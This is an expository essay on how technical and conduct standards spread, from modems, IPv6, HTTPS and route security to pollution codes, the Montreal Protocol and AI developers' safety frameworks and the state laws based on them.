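Firms that disagree about which standard to adopt can also negotiate. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee, in which firms talk before making irrevocable choices, with a market, in which one firm commits and hopes the others will follow.

Suppose two firms each want their own technology to become the standard but would rather share the other's than have no common standard. In the market, each firm commits to its own technology in any given month with a probability of one half. If only one commits, the other follows, but if both commit in the same month, they end up with two standards. The market takes only 1.3 months on average, but ends with two standards a third of the time. In a committee that meets monthly, each firm either insists on its own technology or gives way with equal probability, and they agree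 when exactly one insists. This takes two months on average, but only about one committee in a thousand is still deadlocked after ten meetings.

These probabilities are invented, and in the model the firms choose their own strategies. Farrell and Saloner likewise found that the committee is slower than the market but more likely to achieve coordination, and that it performs better even after allowing for the value of speed. Combining the two, so that firms negotiate but can also commit on their own, works better than the committee alone.

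Modems provide a test. In February 1997, U.S. Robotics began selling x2, a modem that received data over an ordinary telephone line at up to 56 kilobits per second, nearly twice the previous speed. Rockwell and Lucent soon released an incompatible design, K56flex. Customers got the higher speed only if their internet provider had equipment of the same design. Providers therefore had to decide which design to support, and many in the industry expected one of the two to win.

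In a 2006 article, Angelique Augereau, Shane Greenstein and Marc Rysman studied how internet service providers chose between two incompatible designs for 56K modems. They found that a provider was less likely to adopt a design the more of its local competitors had adopted it, which is the opposite of what a cascade would have produced.

Within the coordination game between modem makers and their customers, local providers played another game, in which each could gain by choosing a different design from its rival. Suppose a town has 100 owners of x2 modems, 100 owners of K56flex modems, and two providers that can each support one design. If both support x2, they compete for the same 100 customers and get 50 each. If they choose different designs, each gets 100. A provider that expects its rival to choose x2 therefore chooses K56flex, even if everyone would be better off with a single design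 nationwide.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telephone standards, ended the split. In February 1998 its members agreed on V.90, which drew on both designs, and they formally approved it that September. Owners could upgrade many existing modems with software, so V.90 left fewer people with incompatible modems than a victory for either side would have, and providers and manufacturers adopted it quickly.

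The ITU could not force anyone to adopt V.90, so its endorsement worked as a focal point. Augereau and colleagues only speculated that the providers' wish to be different had prevented the market from settling on one design. *Coordination costs and standard setting*, a separate study of the same episode, argues more broadly that the usual model of a standards war is misleading here, and that events in the market and negotiations at the ITU influenced each other. This is closer to Farrell and Saloner's combination of market and committee than to a committee stepping in after the market had failed.

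### Why committees slow down

The modem makers reached agreement within a year of the first sales, which is fast for a formal standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary organization that writes many of the internet's technical standards, took 774 days on average to approve a standard proposed between 1993 and 2003. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) investigated why IETF committees had become slower.

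One possible reason was money. In the IETF's early days, most participants were academic and government researchers. The share from private companies grew from about half in 1993 to more than 80 percent in 2001, and their companies often had products that would benefit more from one proposal than another. In a committee on instant messaging, for example, Microsoft and AOL submitted competing proposals while fighting over the same issue in the market.

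Technologies might also have become more complicated over the same period. To separate the two explanations, Simcoe used a second type of IETF document, which provides information or describes an experiment but lacks the organization's endorsement. These documents go through the same review, often in the same committee, but companies have little reason to fight over them. If complexity or overworked reviewers had caused the delays, both types would have slowed equally in committees with more company participants.

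Standards took 7.8 days longer, relative to unendorsed documents, for each additional percentage point of private-sector participation, measured by the e-mail addresses on a committee's mailing list. Private-sector participation grew by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies an extra eight months for a typical standard. The estimate falls to 5.4 days in comparisons within the same committee, and rises to 12.3 days when Simcoe corrects for the possibility that controversial standards ended up as unendorsed documents. The delays were longest for applications, where companies were developing new products, and shorter for the basic protocols that the internet already relied on.

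In Simcoe's model, delay becomes excessive when committee members disagree and concessions are costly. If the winner can fully compensate the losers, for instance by licensing its patents cheaply, the committee takes the right amount of time despite the disagreement. Measured relative to unendorsed documents, proposals by academics and nonprofit organizations took about five months longer than others, perhaps because their authors had little to trade. This estimate is less certain because it shrinks to three months and loses statistical significance in comparisons within a committee.

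Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2009) models a standards committee as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give way. Waiting has some value because a firm with a better proposal tends to hold out longer. But the delay can outweigh the benefit of a better standard, in which case choosing at random would be better. A neutral outsider with the power to break deadlocks can do better than either method, even without knowing which proposal is best.

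### A protocol that rivals adopted

AI companies have already agreed, quickly, on one compatibility standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside tools and data such as a calendar, a database or a company's files. Without a shared protocol, developers have to write a separate connector for each combination of assistant and tool, so five assistants and 200 tools require 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each assistant and each tool needs to support only the protocol, which requires 205 implementations.

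Anthropic's main competitors all backed MCP within six months of its publication. Anthropic published it on 25 November 2024 as a free, open standard, with ready-made connectors for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Makers of programming tools were among the first to adopt it. Sam Altman announced on 26 March 2025 that OpenAI would support it across its products, and two weeks later Demis Hassabis said that Google would support it for its Gemini models. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub joined the protocol's steering committee in May.

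In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol, MCP, to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, which looks after widely used open-source software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. The fund now governs MCP, while the protocol's maintainers still make the technical decisions. By then, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers, the programs that connect tools to the protocol.

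Under Katz and Shapiro's result, OpenAI would be the likely holdout because it had the most users. But MCP made assistants compatible with tools, not with one another, so by adopting it OpenAI gained thousands of connectors written by others without giving rivals access to its users. OpenAI also had little of its own to protect, since it had introduced ChatGPT plugins in 2023 and withdrawn them the following year.

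Adopting MCP was also cheap and easy to reverse. A company could support it while keeping its own methods of connecting tools, so it would have lost little if the protocol had failed to spread. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists using several systems at once, along with converters between them, as one way to achieve compatibility without everyone agreeing on a single standard. The other three are independent adoption, negotiation in a committee, and following a leader. MCP spread mostly because companies followed a leader, and negotiation came later. Early adopters of IPv6, the internet's newer addressing system, had a harder time because they paid for equipment that could reach few others.

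The timing of OpenAI's and Google's announcements fits an expectation cascade but doesn't prove one. Both companies could see developers writing connectors at a growing rate, and each might have joined without the other. The Blu-ray case is stronger evidence, since the studios and retailers changed sides right after a single announcement.

The fast and slow cases differ mainly in what the parties stood to lose if a rival's standard won. Toshiba and Sony fought for nearly two years over a format that would earn the winner royalties. The cascade spread through retailers and studios, most of which cared more about ending the contest than about who won. OpenAI and Google likewise owed Anthropic no royalties for using MCP and did not have to abandon a successful product. The modem makers had their own designs to protect, and the internet providers gained customers by differing from their neighbors,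 so an outside body had to propose a compromise. At the IETF, delays grew as more participants had products at stake.

Companies that care mostly about matching one another can also settle on an unfinished standard. The first version of MCP had no standard way for a remote tool to check who was connecting to it and what they were allowed to do. The maintainers added one in March 2025, after developers had built many connectors without it.

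## The record in standards that cost their adopters

Adopting MCP was only a small burden for OpenAI and Google, and both benefited immediately. A conduct standard, by contrast, burdens its adopters largely for the benefit of others, so a company may want everyone else to adopt it while staying out itself. Pollution rules are the usual example, but several internet standards have a similar problem. Some have spread to nearly everyone, while others have spread slowly over decades.

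### Encrypted web pages

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, so nobody in between can read or alter the page. The site's owner bears the cost, and visitors get most of the protection. To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate from a recognized authority confirming that the site controls its address. Until 2015, most owners had to buy certificates and renew them by hand, and many did without.

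The share of page loads in Google's Chrome browser that were encrypted with HTTPS then rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

The payoffs from encrypting a site changed in two ways just before and during this rise. In December 2015, the nonprofit certificate authority Let's Encrypt opened to the public, offering free certificates that software could install and renew automatically. Browser makers also put unencrypted sites at a disadvantage. In January 2017, Chrome began to warn users about unencrypted pages that asked for passwords, and in July 2018 it labeled every unencrypted page "Not secure". After that, a shop or a bank had good reason to switch to encryption regardless of what other sites did.

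The pages that still lack HTTPS fit this explanation. Most of them are at private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, where getting a certificate is still complicated. On Linux computers, HTTPS accounts for 84 percent of all page loads but nearly 97 percent of those to public sites. But difficulty doesn't explain every case. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic and found that many of them had simply overlooked the switch, which wouldn't have been especially hard for them.

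Other sites' adoption did matter in one way, by making it practical for Chrome to penalize the holdouts more harshly. If Chrome had put a warning on most of the web in 2015, users would have learned to ignore it or changed browsers. Once few holdouts were left, Google scheduled a change for October 2026, when Chrome would start asking users by default for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one such warning a week. A regulator may likewise find it much easier to punish the last few holdouts in an industry than to punish the whole industry at the start.

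### IPv6 after 28 years

Engineers designed IPv6 in 1998 because IPv4, the older system of internet addresses, has room for only about 4.3 billion. A device with only an IPv6 address can't communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. A network that adopts IPv6 therefore has to keep running IPv4 as well, and pays for both until nearly everyone else has moved. A network that holds out can buy spare IPv4 addresses or have many customers share one. It even benefits when others adopt IPv6. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services* (2026) notes that wider use of IPv6 has eased the pressure on the market for IPv4 addresses. The payoff of t·x represents this effect in the running example.

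The industry did try a focal point, a common date of the kind that works for one-way streets. On 6 June 2012, which the Internet Society had publicized as World IPv6 Launch, Google, Facebook and several large internet providers switched IPv6 on permanently. At the time, fewer than 1 percent of Google's users connected over IPv6. The share first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10 percent, according to *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026).

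That is an average gain of about 3.6 percentage points a year. Shopifreaks' *Google data shows IPv6 carried 50.1% of internet traffic* (2026) gives 46.33 percent for a year earlier, so the most recent gain was similar. If networks had been waiting for enough others to move, adoption should have sped up on the way to half, but there has been no recent surge. Networks seem to move when they run short of old IPv4 addresses, which happens at different times in different places. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), from APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, stresses how uneven the spread has been.

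Google's figure is also on the high side. APNIC puts worldwide use at 43 percent, and the network company Cloudflare puts it at 40. The engineer Randy Bush objected that Google mostly measures "us humans looking at youtube". In Bush (2026), *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, he pointed out that IPv6 makes up about 10 percent of the traffic at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks hand traffic to one another.

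### Who may announce a route

Networks route internet traffic by announcing to one another which addresses they can reach. By default, nothing stops a network from announcing addresses that belong to somebody else. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan but mistakenly announced YouTube's addresses to the world, cutting off the site in many countries for about two hours.

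Under the main remedy, the holder of a block of addresses signs a record, called a Route Origin Authorization, that names the network allowed to announce that block. Other networks then check announcements against these records and reject any that don't match. The hosting firm AVSISP (2026) describes signing as filling in a form, which protects the signer only if others check. Checking takes continuous work, and a network that checks will occasionally drop a legitimate route because of someone else's typing error.

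Signing is worth more to a network as more carriers check signatures, and checking is worth more as more networks sign. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that signing costs a network 1 and a hijacking would cost it 10 if nobody checked. If carriers that check handle a share f of the traffic, signing saves 10f, which exceeds its cost once f is above 10 percent. A few of the largest carriers can raise f above that level by themselves, and thousands of small networks then gain by signing without having to guess what other small networks will do.

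Signed routes became a majority of IPv4 routes on 1 May 2024, according to *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024). *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026) puts their share at 56.5 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 61.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and credits the increase to both education and requirements by service providers. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026), which uses a different count, reports a record 67.4 percent on 29 June 2026.

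Voluntary norms probably explain only part of this. Since 2014, networks have been able to join MANRS, a set of routing security norms that the Internet Society promotes. When the world had just passed 50 percent, MANRS participants were at 71 percent. But careful networks are more likely to join, so some of that lead would exist without the program.

Large companies could promote adoption more directly. Amazon requires customers who bring their own addresses to its cloud to create a signed authorization for them first. IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* reports that in February 2026 the international carrier Sparkle joined Deutsche Telekom and Bell Canada in rejecting routes that fail the check. The fastest change came in China, where ROA coverage rose from 4 to 81 percent within months, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. State-owned carriers run most of China's networks,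 so the increase may have required only a few decisions.

A more ambitious standard, BGPsec, has hardly been adopted. It requires every network along a route to sign the route announcement in turn, and a single network that hasn't adopted it strips out the signatures, as the network vendor EveryWAN explains. If 60 percent of networks adopted BGPsec at random, a route through four of them would have full protection only 13 percent of the time. Early adopters would pay for almost no protection, much like the players in the game where one low effort spoils everyone's result.

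### Two codes for polluters

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization. A facility has to review its environmental practices, make a plan, assign responsibility for it and have a way to correct problems, but the standard sets no limits on pollution. An outside auditor usually certifies that the facility has met these requirements. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

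The number of ISO 14001 certificates worldwide rose from 1,491 in 1996 to 36,464 in 2001 and 362,610 in 2017, according to the German environment agency's chart *Weltweite Anzahl an ISO 14001 Zertifikaten* (Umweltbundesamt, 2025). After a change in the survey method, the number rose from 307,059 in 2018 to 529,853 in 2022.

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash explain this growth by reputation. Regulators, neighbors and customers can't observe most of what a factory does, and a certificate gives them some evidence of how it operates. Some customers require certification, as Ford has of its suppliers. But Potoski and Prakash note in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* that if every firm belonged, membership would do little to distinguish the better ones. Past some point, each new adopter weakens the next one's reason to join, which is the opposite of a cascade. A large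 buyer's requirement doesn't weaken in this way as more firms join.

Potoski and Prakash compared 3,709 US facilities, 151 of them certified, and estimated that certification cut the time a facility spent in violation of clean air rules by about 25 days a year. The estimate depends heavily on their correction for which facilities choose to join. On average, certified facilities were in violation 11.4 percent of the time and the rest 12.5 percent, a difference of only about four days a year. Their companion study, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than others did.

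The cross-country evidence is thinner. In *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) found that a 1 percent increase in certification was associated with 0.064 percent less sulfur dioxide, but they found no significant relationship with water pollution. They had expected a weaker effect on water pollution because it is harder to see.

The chemical industry's code followed a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Polls showed that the public blamed the industry as a whole, so no company could repair its reputation alone. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership. Companies graded their own progress, and a board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

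In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested the program on 3,606 facilities, using government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. When they controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that membership did not help.

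Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, nonmembers began improving faster, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn attention to the firms outside it. It may also have worked as a "smoke screen", since membership made a company look as responsible as DuPont, a fellow member, to anyone who couldn't inspect the company's plants.

### What audits and expulsion add

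An auditor and a penalty can together deter cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, but Responsible Care had no auditor and, in practice, no penalty. The association could expel members but never did so for breaking the code. Expulsion would also have deprived a company only of the benefits of membership, and antitrust law limits how competitors may punish one another.

In 2005, the industry added the audits it had lacked by requiring every member to have an outside firm certify its management system, under rules modeled on ISO 14001 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). In the published version of that study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification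 on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

This is a better test of auditing than the ISO 14001 studies, because members had to accept the audits. It doesn't prove that audits are useless, since laws covered 75 percent of the code's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988, which left the code less to add. The auditors also checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution, not how much it emitted. The equivalent for an AI standard would be an auditor who confirms that a company has a safety process without testing its models.

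Accidents may be a partial exception to the code's poor record. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents in the years before outside certification. One plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbors.

American nuclear power companies had a code with stronger enforcement. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The threat of punishment was credible because somebody outside the industry could carry it out. The industry also had few companies, and regulation limited competition between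 them, so it is hard to know how well the arrangement would work among AI developers.

### The treaty that made joining pay

Governments have used trade for the same purpose. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country gains from an intact ozone layer whether or not it gives up CFCs, so each has a reason to leave the effort to others. The treaty therefore barred members from trading CFCs, and certain products containing them, with countries that had not joined.

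Scott Barrett argued in his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft* that these restrictions turned joining into a coordination game with a tipping point. Joining cuts a country off from most of the world when few others belong, but staying out has that effect once most countries have joined.

For example, suppose ten countries play the prisoner's dilemma at t = 5. Each loses 3 if the ban separates it from all nine others, and proportionally less if the ban separates it from only some of them.

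| Others that have joined | Join, no ban | Stay out, no ban | Join, with ban | Stay out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.78 | 3.89 | 1.11 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 2.89 | 4.44 | 2.56 | 1.78 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

With the ban, a country does better by joining once eight of the other nine have joined, so full membership is an equilibrium. In general, if a country loses s when it is cut off from all the others, the tipping share is (6 + s)/(5 + 2s). This share is below 1 only when s is greater than 1, and it stays above one half however valuable the trade is.

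The ban also makes a lone member worse off, at −9 instead of −6. The treaty's entry conditions mattered because the ban can't start a large group, although it can hold one together. The treaty would take effect only once at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. It took effect on 1 January 1989 with about 30 members, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

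A ban deters outsiders only if they believe the members will impose it. In the example, nine members lose 0.33 each by cutting off a single outsider, which they can easily bear. Barrett pointed out that real members had another reason to impose the ban, because the restrictions kept CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

Payoffs under the Montreal Protocol depended on more than trade restrictions. In 1990, the members set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs of switching, and China and India joined soon afterward. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, expected to sell the substitutes. The United States, a powerful member from the start, would have gained even by acting alone, since its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs unilaterally would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion. Few AI companies think they are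 in that position.

### When one market's rule becomes everyone's

A large market can sometimes spread a rule without a treaty. Federal law lets California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the national ones. Since 1977 it has also let other states adopt California's limits, and more than a dozen have. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel called this spread of stricter rules the California effect. Manufacturers that have to meet the strict rule anyway would often rather build one version of a car than two, and once they comply, they have a reason to want their competitors bound by it too.

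The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a "Brussels effect" in 2012, in which companies apply European Union rules worldwide. She argued that this happens when the EU market is large, its regulators are capable and strict, the target of the regulation can't escape by moving, and companies can't cheaply treat Europe differently.

The last condition is a comparison of costs. Suppose a company sells 100 devices, a rule adds 1 to the cost of each, and maintaining a separate version for the rest of the world costs 50. If 25 of the devices go to Europe, following the rule everywhere costs 100 and keeping two versions costs 75, so the company follows the rule only in Europe. If 60 go to Europe, keeping two versions costs 110, so the company follows the rule everywhere. Its decision does not depend on what its rivals do, so nobody has to coordinate.

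Apple has complied with one EU law by changing its phones worldwide and with another, at first, by changing them only in the EU. The EU required a common charging port on phones from the end of 2024, and Apple changed the iPhone's port worldwide in 2023. When another EU law made Apple permit rival app stores on the iPhone, it at first allowed them only in the EU. Making two versions of hardware is expensive, while the same software can follow different rules by checking where the user is.

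Privacy law has had mixed effects too. When the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights to customers everywhere. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which put them beyond the regulation's reach. Companies are more likely to apply an AI law worldwide if it covers how they train and test a model than if it covers what the model may tell users in a particular country.

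The strict jurisdiction also needs the power to keep its rule. In June 2025, Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission for California's plan to end sales of new gasoline cars by 2035.

### How much expectations did by themselves

None of these costly standards became nearly universal through changed expectations alone. World IPv6 Launch was the clearest attempt to change expectations, with a well-known date and famous participants, but IPv6 adoption continued to climb slowly for 14 years. With HTTPS and the EU's charging port, the payoffs changed so much that most adopters gained by complying regardless of what others did.

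Expectations mattered more where changed payoffs left two equilibria, as a modest fine did in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. A trade ban could pressure countries to join the Montreal Protocol only if they believed most others would join, and a network that signs its routes relies on large carriers to check them.

The sample favors standards that succeeded, or at least survived long enough for someone to count their adopters. It tends to miss cases like Do Not Track, a signal proposed by researchers in 2009 that lets a browser ask websites not to track its user. All the major browsers came to offer it, which made it prominent. But websites earned money from tracking, most of them ignored the signal, and the group writing the standard disbanded in 2019. A similar signal, Global Privacy Control, has done better where the law supports it. California requires businesses to honor it, and in 2022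 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that included its failure to do so.

The bias could also run the other way. If an announcement alone gets an industry to accept a modest burden, the change may draw too little attention for economists to study it, whereas trade bans and fines leave a record. The cases are therefore better evidence that costly standards often require a change in payoffs than that expectations alone are never enough.

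## AI safety frameworks: adoption by companies and conversion into law

AI developers have their own conduct standard, the safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. One company published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven others followed. Within three years, the European Union and three American states had laws that required something similar. The sequence was a cascade only if earlier adoptions persuaded later adopters. A deadline or a government's request could also have produced it.

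### From one company to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The policy grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, described the nearest levels in detail, and left the later ones mostly undefined.

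OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Announcing a later revision of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) credited that policy with encouraging both companies "within a few months", though Google DeepMind's framework came eight months after Anthropic's policy. Both companies had another reason to write one. Before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including how they would match safeguards to growing capabilities. The dates don't establish whether Anthropic's example or the government's request mattered more.

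At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Only three of the sixteen had released detailed policies before signing, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies signed later, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, when METR updated its comparison.

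The other eight signers had not done what they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six without a framework: 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France, Inflection in the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices such as phones.

The timing suggests that the deadline was the main reason companies published frameworks. In the eight months after Seoul, only Naver and Magic did so. Then Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. A threshold cascade would have spread the adoptions over those months. The Seoul promise worked more like a shared date for everyone to act. World IPv6 Launch also set a date, but publishing a framework takes far less effort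 than running two networks at once.

### What the frameworks have in common

METR's comparison shows how many of the twelve frameworks contained each of nine elements in late 2025.

| Element | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards | 9 |
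| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

(Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.)

All twelve companies promised safeguards and said they might revise their policies. Four named no conditions under which they would stop developing a model. Eleven policies covered chemical or biological weapons, but only six covered AI speeding up AI research, which many researchers consider one of AI's most dangerous abilities.

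These are counts of what the documents mention. A company that says it will stop development if risks become unacceptable gets the same mark as one that names the test result at which it would stop. Securing model weights is very expensive, but mentioning it in a framework takes little effort, so its inclusion in eleven frameworks is little evidence of how well any company protects its weights. The comparison is good evidence that companies settled on a common outline, but it only weakly supports the claim that they behave alike.

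### A European code and one prominent refusal

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". In July 2025, experts appointed by the European Commission published a code of practice that gives developers one accepted way to comply. Its safety chapter follows the pattern of the companies' frameworks. A signer must define measurable risk tiers based on what its model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached.

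OpenAI said on 11 July that it would sign the code. Meta refused a week later. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. If developers had been waiting for one another, a refusal by a company of that size could have stopped others from signing. But Anthropic announced three days later that it would sign, and Google did so on 30 July. The Commission's first list, at the start of August, had 26 signers, including Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest. None of the leading Chinese developers signed.

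Meta's refusal to sign the European code probably had little effect because Meta gained so little from it. The Act binds every developer that sells in the EU, and those that don't sign the code must show in some other way that they comply. Companies were therefore choosing between two ways of meeting the same obligations, and the choice hardly depended on what their rivals did. Mistral's case shows how much the legal background matters, since it signed the code although it had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

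### One text in three states

California was the first American state to turn the companies' outline into law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of federal rules.

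New York's legislature had by then passed a different bill, the RAISE Act. It barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the entire text with California's law or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. That version closely follows California's law, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. It drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and lowers the maximum fine to $3 million.

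Hochul's stated reason was that the original bill was not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Critics saw a concession to powerful companies, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) described her proposal as a complete rewrite. Both accounts are consistent with California's text having become a focal point. A governor who wanted to weaken the bill could point to an existing law that companies already had to follow, whereas she would have had to defend a weaker text of her own line by line. California's law may have drawn New York away from a stricter standard that its legislators had already passed, as the conspicuous red slice drew some players away from a better slice.

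Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) described the bill as part of a push for a national framework led by the states. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies, almost word for word, the rules in California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* on what developers may redact from published documents. Both laws require developers to describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their frameworks. All three states apply their main duties to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

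Where the two earlier laws differed, Illinois mostly adopted the stricter version, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
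| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with more duties |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

The audit was the main addition. Legislators revised it to meet objections from Anthropic and others, the Daily Herald reported, and postponed it from 2027 to 2028. The auditor checks whether a company has followed the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The audit resembles the chemical industry's certification, which had no discernible effect on emissions.

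Copying a law gets easier as more states do it. A company that already complies with California's law can meet an identical one elsewhere at almost no extra cost, whereas a different text would require new compliance and legal work. The company therefore has little reason to fight the identical law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. As with the Brussels effect, this happens without any agreement among the companies.

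But three states are a small sample, and the same people influenced all three laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass all of them. Illinois also had alternatives. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded developers from liability for some disasters if they published a safety protocol or complied with EU requirements instead. The evidence for a focal text is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a cascade among states.

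Companies can now be fined for breaking their own published policies or lying about them, which was not possible when the frameworks were only voluntary. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's sales, whereas the EU can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A small fine may be enough to make companies publish a document, which is easy, but it would not be enough to make them delay a valuable product. None of the three laws requires such a delay unless the company's own framework does, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic now publishes a separate compliance framework for its legal duties and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

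### Two powers of ten

Lawmakers have used the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model to decide which developers to regulate. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's vetoed bill used the same figure, and the three state laws adopted it after President Trump revoked the order. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk.

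Neither the American threshold of 10^26 operations nor the European threshold of 10^25 marks a known point of danger. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the American threshold was a little above the strongest models and the European threshold a little below. Many figures in that range would have served equally well. Legislators chose powers of ten, as most people did when Schelling asked them to try to name the same sum of money as one another. Once 10^26 was in one document, precedent favored using it in the next.

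Compute thresholds are practical because a developer knows before training begins whether a model will exceed them, and can count the operations without judging how dangerous the resulting model is. Illinois also counts the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by improving an earlier model in several steps.

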